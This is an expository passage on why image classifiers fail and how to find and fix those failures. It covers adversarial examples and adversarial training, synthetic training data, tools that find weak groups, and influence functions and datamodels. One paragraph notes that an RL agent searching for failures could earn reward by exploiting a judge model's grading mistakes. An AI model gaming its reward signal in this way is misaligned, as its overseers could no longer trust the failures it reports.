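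These patterns also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained separately on similar photographs are likely to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled images and found that the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for another network.

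The experiments trace adversarial examples partly to patterns in the training data, but these patterns are very different from bubbles or chest drains. Anyone could see the bubbles once a heatmap had highlighted them, whereas people can compare a cat and its altered copy side by side without seeing what changed. The patterns also aren't shortcuts in the usual sense, because they still predict the label on new photographs unless someone tampers with them. Taking more photographs in the same way would only add more examples of the same patterns.

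### Some adversarial examples are bugs

Alternatively, adversarial examples may exploit accidental flaws in a particular network and have nothing to do with the data. Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some do. Nakkiran looked for changes that fooled one network while ten similar networks still gave the right answer, then repeated the experiment with mislabelled images. The table gives results for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

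| Type of adversarial example | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on normal images after training on the mislabelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. A new network trained on them learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels, as one would expect if the changes to the images contained no real pattern.

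Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features. Its images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a sensible classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, changes of 0.01 made it misclassify almost every test image. After one pass through the data, before it had memorized the wrong labels, the network was still robust. In this case, Bob could fix the problem by correcting the labels.

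In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results and said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim, but they show that a diagnosis can be right about the adversarial examples that standard methods find and wrong about others.

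Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a newer explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They argue that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so a small change to several of them can look like a large change to another. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed the robustness. For a real image classifier, a ResNet-18, they showed only the reverse effect, that making the network robust reduced its superposition.

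*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two explanations by arguing that a network trained to be robust stops using non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. If this also holds for photographs, the reduced superposition may result from removing those features, and the ResNet-18 evidence would fit either explanation.

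### Confident answers from a few pixels

Networks can also rely on meaningless patterns in unaltered images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. They blanked out pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs one at a time, always choosing the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% (51 of 1,024) were left.

A ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8% of images that kept only 51 of their pixels, compared with 95.2% of the full images. On average, it was slightly more confident on the 51-pixel images than on the full ones. Four people who looked at 100 of the 51-pixel images classified only 19.2% correctly.

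This comparison is somewhat unfair to people. The network had processed the whole photograph before the pixels were chosen, so the choice of pixels may reveal the network's answer. Another ResNet-18, trained the same way, correctly classified only 25.8% of images from the pixels chosen for the first one. Carter and colleagues reply that new networks trained only on the chosen pixels reached about 95%, so the pixels must contain patterns that generalize. But those networks could also have learned to infer the answer from which pixels were chosen. The results with randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem. A network trained and tested on 51 random pixels per image was right 51.3% of the time, about five times the rate expected from guessing. CIFAR-10 therefore contains a lot of information that people would struggle to use, though perhaps not as much as the main result suggests.

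On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9% of an image's pixels to classify it with at least 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the borders, away from the object. They showed the edge of the plate and the table in one picture of a pizza, and sky in a picture of a traffic light.

An ordinary test set can't reveal overinterpretation or shortcuts, because its images contain the same patterns as the training images. A network that recognizes pizza by the plate does well as long as the test pizzas are on plates too. Photographs from another source might lower its accuracy, but they wouldn't show which pattern was responsible. Carter and colleagues had to remove parts of the images to find the patterns.

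Carter and colleagues also found two partial remedies. One is to combine the answers of several networks, which rely on different pixels. The other is to blank out a random 20% of the pixels in every image during both training and testing. This lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. They say neither remedy replaces better training data, but they don't show how to collect photographs without such patterns.

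### Changing the images throughout training

The most successful defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the version that is hardest for the current network:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i).$$

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst version of every image, much as group DRO, which researchers used on Waterbirds, minimizes the loss on the worst group. Before each update, a program searches for changes to the images that raise the network's loss. The network then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. The program searches again each time an image comes up, because the weights have changed since the last search.

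Adversarial training repairs the dataset continually as the network trains. It removes the advantage of using non-robust features, because whenever the network relies on one, the search for adversarial examples can alter that feature to cause a misclassification.

If an engineer tries to save time by adding a single set of adversarial examples to the training set, those examples target the weaknesses of only one version of the network. The network can learn to resist those changes to the images and still be vulnerable to others, including ones that become harmful only as its weights change.

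Training on a fixed set of altered images can even make a network misclassify normal photographs. Suppose an engineer alters every photograph of a cat so that an ordinary network classifies it as a deer, keeps the correct label "cat", and does the same for the other classes. In this training set, the faint deer pattern predicts "cat". Nakkiran points out that this is the mislabelled experiment with the class names shifted. A network trained only on these images should therefore label normal photographs as a neighbouring class 43.7% of the time, even though every training label was correct. With adversarial training, the search would start working against the deer pattern as soon as the network began to use it to predict "cat".

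Repeating the search isn't enough if the search is poor. Some methods save computation by taking only one step to find each change. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes how networks trained this way can suddenly lose nearly all their robustness while remaining accurate on normal images. The usual ten-step search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as normal.

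### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that are useful on normal photographs, so some loss of accuracy is expected. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss by comparing 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On normal CIFAR-10 images, networks trained to be robust to changes of up to 8/255 were an average of 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, where the limit was 4/255, the average loss compared with ordinary networks of the same design was 8.5 points.

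The loss was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. It averaged 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches in design. Giving up useful features may cause a larger loss when there are more classes, because similar classes are easier to confuse.

These averages include networks from as early as 2018, and newer ones lose less accuracy. The top network on RobustBench correctly classifies 93.68% of normal CIFAR-10 images, compared with around 95% to 96% for similar ordinary networks in Bunzel's figures. This comparison probably understates the accuracy lost by making networks robust, because the newer robust networks also trained on many millions of synthetic images, which might improve ordinary networks too.

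### What synthetic images add

Robust networks need more training images than ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training discards part of the information in each image. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers have used image generators to make more. The table shows RobustBench results for WideResNet-70-16, a large network, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

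| Year | Synthetic images | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Accuracy rose on both normal and altered images. Going from 1 million to 100 million images helped less than later switching to a better generator, although the training methods also changed between these results.

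Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, ran a better controlled comparison. They trained one network design on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and kept the other settings the same. With only real images, it was right about 77.2% of normal images and 56.9% of altered ones. When 90% of the images were synthetic, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. With only synthetic images, the results were almost as good. (The attack in this comparison was weaker than the one RobustBench uses.)

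Training on generated images therefore fixes much of the weakness without anyone identifying the non-robust features. Generators may also help by providing their internal features as an additional training signal, but in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), this raised accuracy on altered images only from 67.3% to 67.9%.

### The best results so far and the limits of scale

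As of April 2026, the best verified result on RobustBench was 73.71% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to achieve it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed their network first in June.

Two other reported results are higher. *MeanSparse* (2024) added an operation to the same network and reported 75.28%, but RobustBench lowered this to 73.10% after stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97%, with 95.76% on normal images, for a network that is not on the leaderboard. Their network may be the best, but the *MeanSparse* correction is a reason to wait for more tests. Robustness is much lower on CIFAR-100, where the best verified figure on RobustBench is 42.66%.

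Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained hundreds of networks on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are constants. Better synthetic images lower $B$ and $E$. Making $N$ and $D$ larger shrinks the first two terms, but $E$ remains.

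Using the formula, they trained a network that did about one percentage point better than the previous record holder with the same amount of computation and less than a third of the size. But the formula also predicts that accuracy on altered images will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Their best network took somewhat more than $10^{21}$. This estimate extends the formula far beyond the experiments and assumes current methods, so a better training method could make it irrelevant.

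The predicted limit may come partly from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong. Their average accuracy on the full test was 90.5%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The researchers judged that 727 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, because they had become ambiguous or looked like another class. Without these 727, the network's accuracy was 79.5% and the human average was 96.5%. Three team members are a small and possibly biased sample, but their results suggest that a limit of 8/255 sometimes permits changes that people can see.

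This fits the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues. If a network no longer relies on faint patterns, an attack has to change something visible to fool it. But adversarial training doesn't make a network classify images the way people do. Carter and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, and it too made confident predictions from small sets of pixels that meant nothing to people.

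## Automatic search for weak groups, and new images to repair them

Balancing the groups in Waterbirds worked because the dataset's makers had recorded each bird's background. An engineer trying to explain a model's mistakes has no such record. Before building the debugging tool in *HiBug*, Chen, Li and Xu (2023) talked to machine learning developers about how they handle failures. Developers typically go through the failures by hand, try to summarize what the failures have in common, collect new data that fits the pattern and retrain the model. This is Bob's method, and it takes a lot of work.

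Several tools now automatically search for a group of images on which a classifier does badly and describe the group in words. Some also find or generate new training images. The tools find real weaknesses, but people who use them still often draw the wrong conclusion. Retraining on the new images usually raises accuracy, though in some experiments most of the gain came from having more images and only a little from the diagnosis.

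### A direction that predicts mistakes

If a classifier's mistakes have something in common, a much simpler classifier should be able to predict them. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, built a method on this idea. Their main example is a network that labels faces "old" or "young". They planted a shortcut in its training set by including four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. For the class "old", the method works as follows:

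1. Run the network on labelled faces that it has not trained on, and record which ones it gets right.
2. Use CLIP to turn each face into a list of numbers $x$.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the faces the network got right from those it got wrong. It computes a score $h(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which is negative when a mistake is likely. The list $w$ is a direction in CLIP's space, and moving against it leads to harder faces.
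4. Look at the faces with the most negative scores. Here they were old women.
5. Score a list of candidate captions in the same way. If $r$ is CLIP's list for a general caption, "a photo of a person", and $c$ is its list for a more specific one, then $\hat{c} = (c-r)/\|c-r\|$ represents what the specific caption adds. The caption with the most negative $h(\hat{c})$ describes the failure.
6. Add new photographs with very negative scores to the training set, or give the caption to an image generator and add the results.

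The method uses CLIP because the network's own features can be misleading. If the network has memorized the few old women in its training set, for example, its features for them would not resemble those for other old women.

Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those that the method flagged as likely mistakes. In another test, Jain and colleagues took 20 broad classes with five subclasses each and removed most of the training images of one subclass in each, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The method's top caption named the depleted subclass in 80% of the broad classes, compared with 20% for guessing.

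The captions came from templates that the researchers had filled in by hand. The 297 captions for faces include the words "man" and "woman", and the method could name gender only because the researchers had included those words. The method also finds just one direction per class, so it may miss a second cause of failure in the same class.

A classifier can be right about an image that the method flags. For a network that detects fluid around the lungs, the method flagged 28.1% of the X-rays without fluid, but the network misclassified only 12.6% of the X-rays without fluid, so it was right about at least 55% of the flagged images. The X-ray beam had passed from front to back in 59.8% of the flagged images, compared with 38.2% of all the X-rays without fluid. Patients must be well enough to stand for the usual back-to-front view, so the network may have been using the front-to-back view as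 a sign of illness.

Identifying a weak group did not guarantee fixing it. When Jain and colleagues doubled the weight of the flagged faces in the training set, accuracy on old women rose only from 54.2% to 56.8%. Doubling the weight of the true minority groups gave 56.9%, so the diagnosis was almost as useful as the true group labels. But accuracy on old women was still far below the 90% on old men. The network had fitted its training set almost perfectly, and the Waterbirds experiments showed that reweighting does little for such a network.

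Jain and colleagues generated 100 images per class from their method's captions for hard groups, such as white cats on grass for the cat class in CIFAR-10, and retrained the last layer. Accuracy on the real photographs that best matched the captions improved more than it did with generic generated images. But overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. Generic generated images lowered it to 78.4%, so about half of the loss seems to come from training on synthetic images of any kind.

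### Clusters, human testers and tables of attributes

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also starts from CLIP's representation but looks for clusters. Its clustering algorithm uses each image's label and the classifier's prediction, so a cluster tends to contain similar images with similar mistakes. One class can have several clusters, so Domino can find more than one failure. The researchers tested it on 1,235 problems with a known weak group. The causes included rare subclasses, misleading correlations and wrong labels, and some of the data were brain-wave recordings. Domino found the group in 36% of the problems, while no earlier method found it in more than 23%. It gave the group's exact name in 35%.

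*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that lets a person direct the search. The user types a description, and the tool fetches matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. The user marks the ones the classifier gets wrong, and the tool then fetches more images like those. A language model suggests further descriptions to try. The groups that users found had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by automatic clustering. Fine-tuning on images from the users' groups raised accuracy on those groups from 72.6% to 91.2%, without lowering accuracy on ImageNet.

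Each round of AdaVision brings new images, so the user soon learns whether a suspected weakness extends beyond the first few mistakes, whereas a cluster may fit only those mistakes. However, the user explores only the descriptions that seem worth trying. Chen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of effort and can't guarantee that the user finds most of the failures.

Their own tool, HiBug, names the groups before it looks for mistakes. It asks ChatGPT which attributes might matter for the task, such as hair colour or age. A second model, BLIP, records the value of each attribute for each image. HiBug then calculates the classifier's accuracy for every value and combination of values. On problems with a strong misleading correlation, it named the responsible feature in 72.6% of 457 cases.

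HiBug's groups always have a clear description, whereas a person may struggle to say what the images in a cluster share. But HiBug can't find a failure that depends on an attribute missing from its table. It would have exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs only if ChatGPT had listed bubbles as an attribute.

### Whether the diagnoses are right

A tool that selects misclassified images can make a group look weak even if the classifier gets most of it right. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a tool returns only the other 10%, every photograph the user sees is misclassified, and the user concludes that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

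To measure how often tools find real blind spots, Plumb and colleagues planted some in networks. They trained networks on artificial images of squares, circles and other shapes, and deliberately mislabelled all the training images with certain combinations of features. The networks were wrong about nearly every image with those combinations and right about 99% of the others. They also planted blind spots in networks trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, by mislabelling groups such as images of elephants with people. The table gives the share of planted blind spots that each tool found.

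| Tool | Artificial images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own tool, reduces the network's features to two dimensions before clustering them. All four tools did much worse on photographs than on artificial images, even though a tool had to cover only 50% of a blind spot to succeed on photographs, compared with 80% on artificial images. Tools also missed more blind spots when a network had several, often because they merged two into one, and they had trouble with narrowly defined ones.

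On artificial images, 2% to 9% of the groups the tools reported were false alarms. Nobody can calculate this rate for photographs, because a reported group that the researchers didn't plant might still be a real weakness. Natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, since a classifier rarely fails on every image in a natural group.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested the next step, in which a person looks at a group and decides what is wrong. The researchers trained a network to report which objects appear in COCO photographs, without planting any failures. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where they thought the network did badly. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or random samples of the network's mistakes. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description.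 They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots than Domino, so a tool that does well on planted blind spots may not help people with natural ones.

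Judging by the result for random mistakes, Bob would be right about a third of the time if he looked at 20 failures and guessed the cause. The study could not check 44 of the 180 descriptions because too few photographs matched them. Some of those descriptions may have been of rare groups, where a repair would be especially useful.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two tools. Three students described each group, and all three agreed for only 25% of the groups, including one in which they all saw broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

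### Weak groups that appear by chance

Searching many groups produces false discoveries even if the tool selects images fairly. In one experiment, HiBug checked 4,536 combinations of attributes across 20,000 images, which took about a second. Suppose those images fall into 4,000 groups of five, and the classifier is equally good on all of them, with 90% accuracy. The chance that a given group contains at least two mistakes is

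$$1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.081.$$

About 326 groups would then have an accuracy of 60% or less, although none is weak. Each would have a plausible description, such as "young women with brown hair and a serious expression", and an engineer could easily invent a reason for its low accuracy.

The remedy is to find the groups using one set of images and measure their accuracy again on another. Chen and colleagues did this on three datasets, taking groups whose accuracy was at least 20 points below the classifier's average and collecting new images that matched the same descriptions. On the new images, accuracy was 24 points below average for retail products, but only about 10 points below for faces and for ten ImageNet classes, so at least half of the apparent weakness in those two datasets had disappeared. The same selection error made ImageNetV2 harder than its makers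 intended.

The second test also needs enough images. With 100 new images per group, a group with a true accuracy of 90% would score between about 84% and 96% in most tests, so a true accuracy of 60% would stand out. The engineer must choose the new images by whether they fit the description, without looking at the classifier's predictions, or the problem with the zebras will return. If 300 groups go through the second test, about 15 will still fail by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the threshold should be stricter.

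Some groups are too narrow for this. According to RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023), a tool called PromptAttack found that one network had systematic trouble with small orange minivans photographed from behind in front of a snowy forest. Few collections contain 100 such photographs. An engineer could generate them, but flaws in the generated images might then cause some of the mistakes.

Newer tools can search even more widely. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for failures in programs that locate or outline objects. A language model proposes failure patterns, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, checks them against regions of the images. The paper also introduces a benchmark of real failures labeled by experts, because earlier benchmarks relied mostly on artificial shortcuts such as those in Waterbirds.

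*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains an agent to look for failures. The agent asks a vision-language model questions about images, another model judges the answers, and the agent receives a reward for exposing weaknesses. The search adapts to the model under test, unlike a fixed benchmark, which uses the same questions for every model. But if the judge makes mistakes, the agent could earn rewards by finding questions whose answers the judge misgrades, so people would still need to check some of the reported failures.

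### Repairing a group with edited photographs

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, follow a failure from diagnosis to repair. They label images with attributes, as HiBug does, and look for groups that are both rare and difficult. A group $S$ qualifies if

$$|S| < 0.05\,|D| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{acc}(S) < \text{acc}(D) - 0.01,$$

where $D$ is the whole dataset. The second condition is weak. One of their tasks is to tell whether people in CelebA photographs are wearing lipstick, and one of the groups they chose for repair is people with red hair. Only 621 of the 20,000 validation images show red hair, so the margin of error for the group's accuracy is about 2.4 points, more than twice the required gap. The paper also gives two figures for the group's original accuracy, 89.0% and 90.0%. The overall accuracy was 90.7%, so only the lower figure meets the condition.

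To repair a group, SafeFix edits existing training photographs:

1. It extracts the outlines from a photograph and gives them to an image generator, along with an instruction such as "vibrant red hair". The outlines keep the new image close to the original.
2. It gives the new image the original label, so a person without lipstick still counts as not wearing any.
3. It asks a vision-language model whether the new image has the intended attributes and still fits the label. It discards the image unless every answer is yes.
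4. It adds the remaining images to the training set and trains the network again.

The check is necessary because the generator sometimes makes the wrong change. In one case it gave the background a reddish tint instead of changing the hair. In another it turned a black leather barber's chair pink, as intended, but didn't change the leather to fabric. About 70% to 80% of the images passed.

The table compares SafeFix with other ways of generating images for a ResNet-18. The ImageNet task has ten classes, such as backpacks and rocking chairs, and the images SafeFix added showed pink or fabric-covered objects.

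| Images added | Lipstick, 1,000 added | Ten ImageNet classes, 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| Generated from the class name | 90.9% | 72.0% |
| Generated from HiBug's attributes | 90.9% | 73.3% |
| DA-CDM, an augmentation method designed for object detection | 90.7% | 73.1% |
| SafeFix | 91.7% | 74.1% |

Both main parts of SafeFix, editing real photographs and checking the generated images, contributed. On the lipstick task, checking without editing gave 91.2%, and editing without checking gave 91.4%. Adding 10,000 images instead of 1,000 made almost no difference.

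On the ImageNet task, most of the additional correct answers were outside the groups that Xu and colleagues set out to repair, although they argue that the gains are concentrated there. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% for pink objects and from 65.9% to 75.6% for fabric ones, or about five more correct answers out of 103 and four more out of 41. The network got 59 more of the 2,600 validation images right in total, so at least 50 of those showed objects that were neither pink nor made of fabric. Perhaps seeing the same objects in unusual colours and materials taught the network to rely less on these features, in which case the repair worked mainly as a general augmentation. On the lipstick task, adding 10,000 images gained only eight or nine correct answers among the 621 people with red hair.

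A better test of the diagnosis used a different network, for which red hair was rare but not difficult, while yellow hair was both rare and difficult. Adding images of yellow hair raised that network's accuracy on yellow hair by 5.1 points, whereas adding images of red hair lowered its accuracy on red hair by 0.8 points, or about five people. So it seems to matter which group the engineer picks, although adding images of red hair improved overall accuracy about as much as adding images of yellow hair.

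SafeFix also used the same validation images to find the weak groups and to measure the improvement. Some groups probably looked weak partly because of chance in one training run, and a retrained network would do better on them even without new images. Testing on a fresh set of images, and comparing against several training runs without the new images, would show how much of the gain came from adding them.

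### Adding real photographs

Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, repair failures with photographs from the web, without trying to describe the failures. They chose 160 ImageNet classes on which good classifiers do badly, and downloaded about 950,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the class names. They then took 1,031 ImageNetV2 images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, added the 46 most similar Flickr photographs from the same class for each image to the training set, and trained a new network.

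Singla and colleagues tested the new network on 1,668 other ImageNetV2 images. The original network had been wrong about 719 of these and right about 949. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet's own test images for the 160 classes. Before the repair, this accuracy was 62.9%.

| Photographs added | Wrong before, right now | Right before, wrong now | ImageNet accuracy |
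|---|---|---|---|
| All 952,022 | 166 | 217 | 49.2% |
| 47,426 at random | 145 | 113 | 63.9% |
| 47,426 similar to the mistakes | 213 | 97 | 64.6% |

Choosing similar photographs fixed the most mistakes and caused the fewest new ones. But the new network still misclassified about a tenth of the images that the old one had got right, which the higher average doesn't show. Adding all the photographs caused more mistakes than it fixed, because many of Flickr's search results don't show the object.

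Retraining alone would probably have caused some of these changes, both corrections and new mistakes, because two networks trained on identical data from different random weights disagree about some images. Singla and colleagues did not report a control for this. The comparison with random photographs is safer because both networks were retrained with the same number of additional images. Adding similar photographs produced a net gain of 116 correct answers, while adding random ones produced a net gain of 32.

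The advantage was smaller when Chen and colleagues used HiBug to choose photographs for their own ten ImageNet classes. Adding 1,000 random photographs lowered the error rate from 12.7% to 10.8%, while adding 1,000 from the weak groups instead lowered it to 9.8%. About two thirds of the improvement came from having more photographs. Random photographs may have helped less in Singla's experiment because their labels were unreliable, whereas Chen and colleagues used correct labels.

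Chen and colleagues also tried generated images on the same task. Training with 1,000 images generated to match the weak groups gave an error rate of 10.7%, about the same as with 1,000 random photographs. Using 10,000 gave 8.0%, compared with 8.8% for 10,000 images generated from the class names alone. Each generated image was less useful than a well-chosen photograph, but nobody had to find or label it. HiBug2, HiBug's successor, nevertheless went back to real images, which it finds through web search.

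## Tracing errors to particular training images

The tools in the previous section describe the test images on which a classifier does badly, but they don't identify the training images responsible. Another family of methods starts from a single prediction and looks for the training images that would change it if they were removed and the classifier were retrained.

The fewer training images that must be removed to change a prediction, the more concentrated its cause. On CIFAR-10, for about half of the tested predictions, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to turn the prediction from right to wrong. But the methods behind such figures are much better at finding concentrated causes than causes spread across many images, and they can't trace an error to images missing from the training set.

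### Influence functions

The obvious approach is to remove one image, retrain, check the prediction, and repeat for every image. For CIFAR-10 this takes 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replaced the retraining with a formula from statistics. It estimates how the network's weights would shift if one training image counted slightly less, and how that shift would affect the loss on a test image. With $n$ training images, removing image $z_i$ changes the loss on test image $z$ by approximately

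$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i).$$

Here $\nabla L(z_i)$ and $\nabla L(z)$ measure how the losses on the training image and the test image change with the network's weights. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. A training image has a large influence if it shifts the weights in a direction that strongly affects the test image's loss but has little effect on the average training loss.

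Koh and Liang tried this on a failure they had created themselves, using the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients. Their model predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children left in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children.

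That model was a logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. Removing one example moves that point slightly, and the formula estimates how far. A deep network's loss has many low points, and retraining may end at a different one. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet.

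Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. But this was probably an easier test, because the network had only 2,616 weights and, after removing each image, they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) concludes that influence functions can generally predict only the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning, and that their accuracy declines as training goes on.

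### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did the retraining, but on random subsets, so that every run gave information about thousands of images at once. For one test image, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a random half of the training set, $S$, and train a network on it.
2. Record the network's margin on the test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network is right if the margin is positive.
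3. Repeat this with many different random halves.
4. Find the numbers $b$ and $\theta_i$ for which this formula best predicts the recorded margins:

$$\text{margin}(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i.$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every subset, and $\theta_i$ is the weight of training image $i$. An image with a positive weight helps the network classify the test image correctly, and one with a negative weight hurts. The fit includes a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero unless they clearly improve the predictions.

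Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds to train on one fast chip, so a machine with eight chips could train them all in just over a week. The researchers used the same networks for all 10,000 test images, since each network can classify every image.

On new random halves of the training set, the correlation between the predicted margins and the actual margins, averaged over 100 networks trained on each half, was above 0.99. This figure pools all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others. A more demanding test removed chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, including the images with the highest and lowest weights. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96.

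### How many images a prediction depends on

Suppose a network trained on the full dataset has a margin of 1.0 on a photograph of a cat. If the strongest supporting images each have a weight of 0.12, removing eight of them lowers the predicted margin to 0.04, and removing a ninth lowers it to −0.08, which flips the prediction. If each supporting image has a weight of 0.0005, removing 2,000 only brings the margin down to zero, so more than 2,000 must go. In general, the predicted number is the smallest $k$ for which

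$$\theta_{(1)} + \theta_{(2)} + \dots + \theta_{(k)} > \text{margin},$$

where $\theta_{(1)}$ is the largest weight, $\theta_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on.

Ilyas and colleagues applied this idea to 300 random test images from CIFAR-10. They used the weights to choose which training images to remove, retrained networks without them, and estimated how many had to be removed before the networks misclassified the test image on average. The estimate was fewer than 40 for a fifth of the test images and 250 or fewer for about half (the paper's introduction says fewer than 200). Further retraining confirmed these misclassifications for more than 90% of the 300 images. When they chose images using the best of several older methods, they had to remove more than 600 to flip a fifth of the predictions.

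Mislabelling training images was even more effective than removing them. Wrong labels on 35 well-chosen images flipped half of the predictions, since a wrong label trains the network towards the wrong answer as well as taking away an example of the right one.

The removal counts are upper bounds, because a smaller set that nobody tried might also work. So they are good evidence that many predictions depend on fairly few images, but weaker evidence that the rest depend on many. An engineer can look through 40 photographs in a few minutes, but 250 is a sizable share of a CIFAR-10 class, at 5% of its training images.

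The counts also cover only flips from right to wrong, whereas an engineer usually wants to turn a wrong prediction into a right one. For a misclassified photograph the margin is negative, and the images to remove are those with negative weights. Ilyas and colleagues removed such images in their test of 10 to 1,280 removals, and the predictions remained accurate, so the weights should be useful for repairs too. D3M, which removes the training images that most harm a classifier's performance on the groups it handles poorly, relies on estimates of this kind.

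### Why diffuse causes are harder to detect

A weight of 0.0005 is almost impossible to measure. Suppose that, for all other reasons combined, the margin on the cat photograph varies from network to network with a standard deviation of 1. To estimate one image's weight, an engineer can compare the average margin of the networks trained with the image and those trained without it. If there are $m$ networks, half of each kind, the standard error of the difference is $2/\sqrt{m}$. For the weight to be twice its standard error, the engineer needs

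$$m = \frac{16}{\theta_i^2}$$

networks. A weight of 0.12 requires about 1,100 and a weight of 0.0005 requires 64 million. With 300,000 networks, the small weights would disappear in the noise, and the penalty would probably set most of them to zero.

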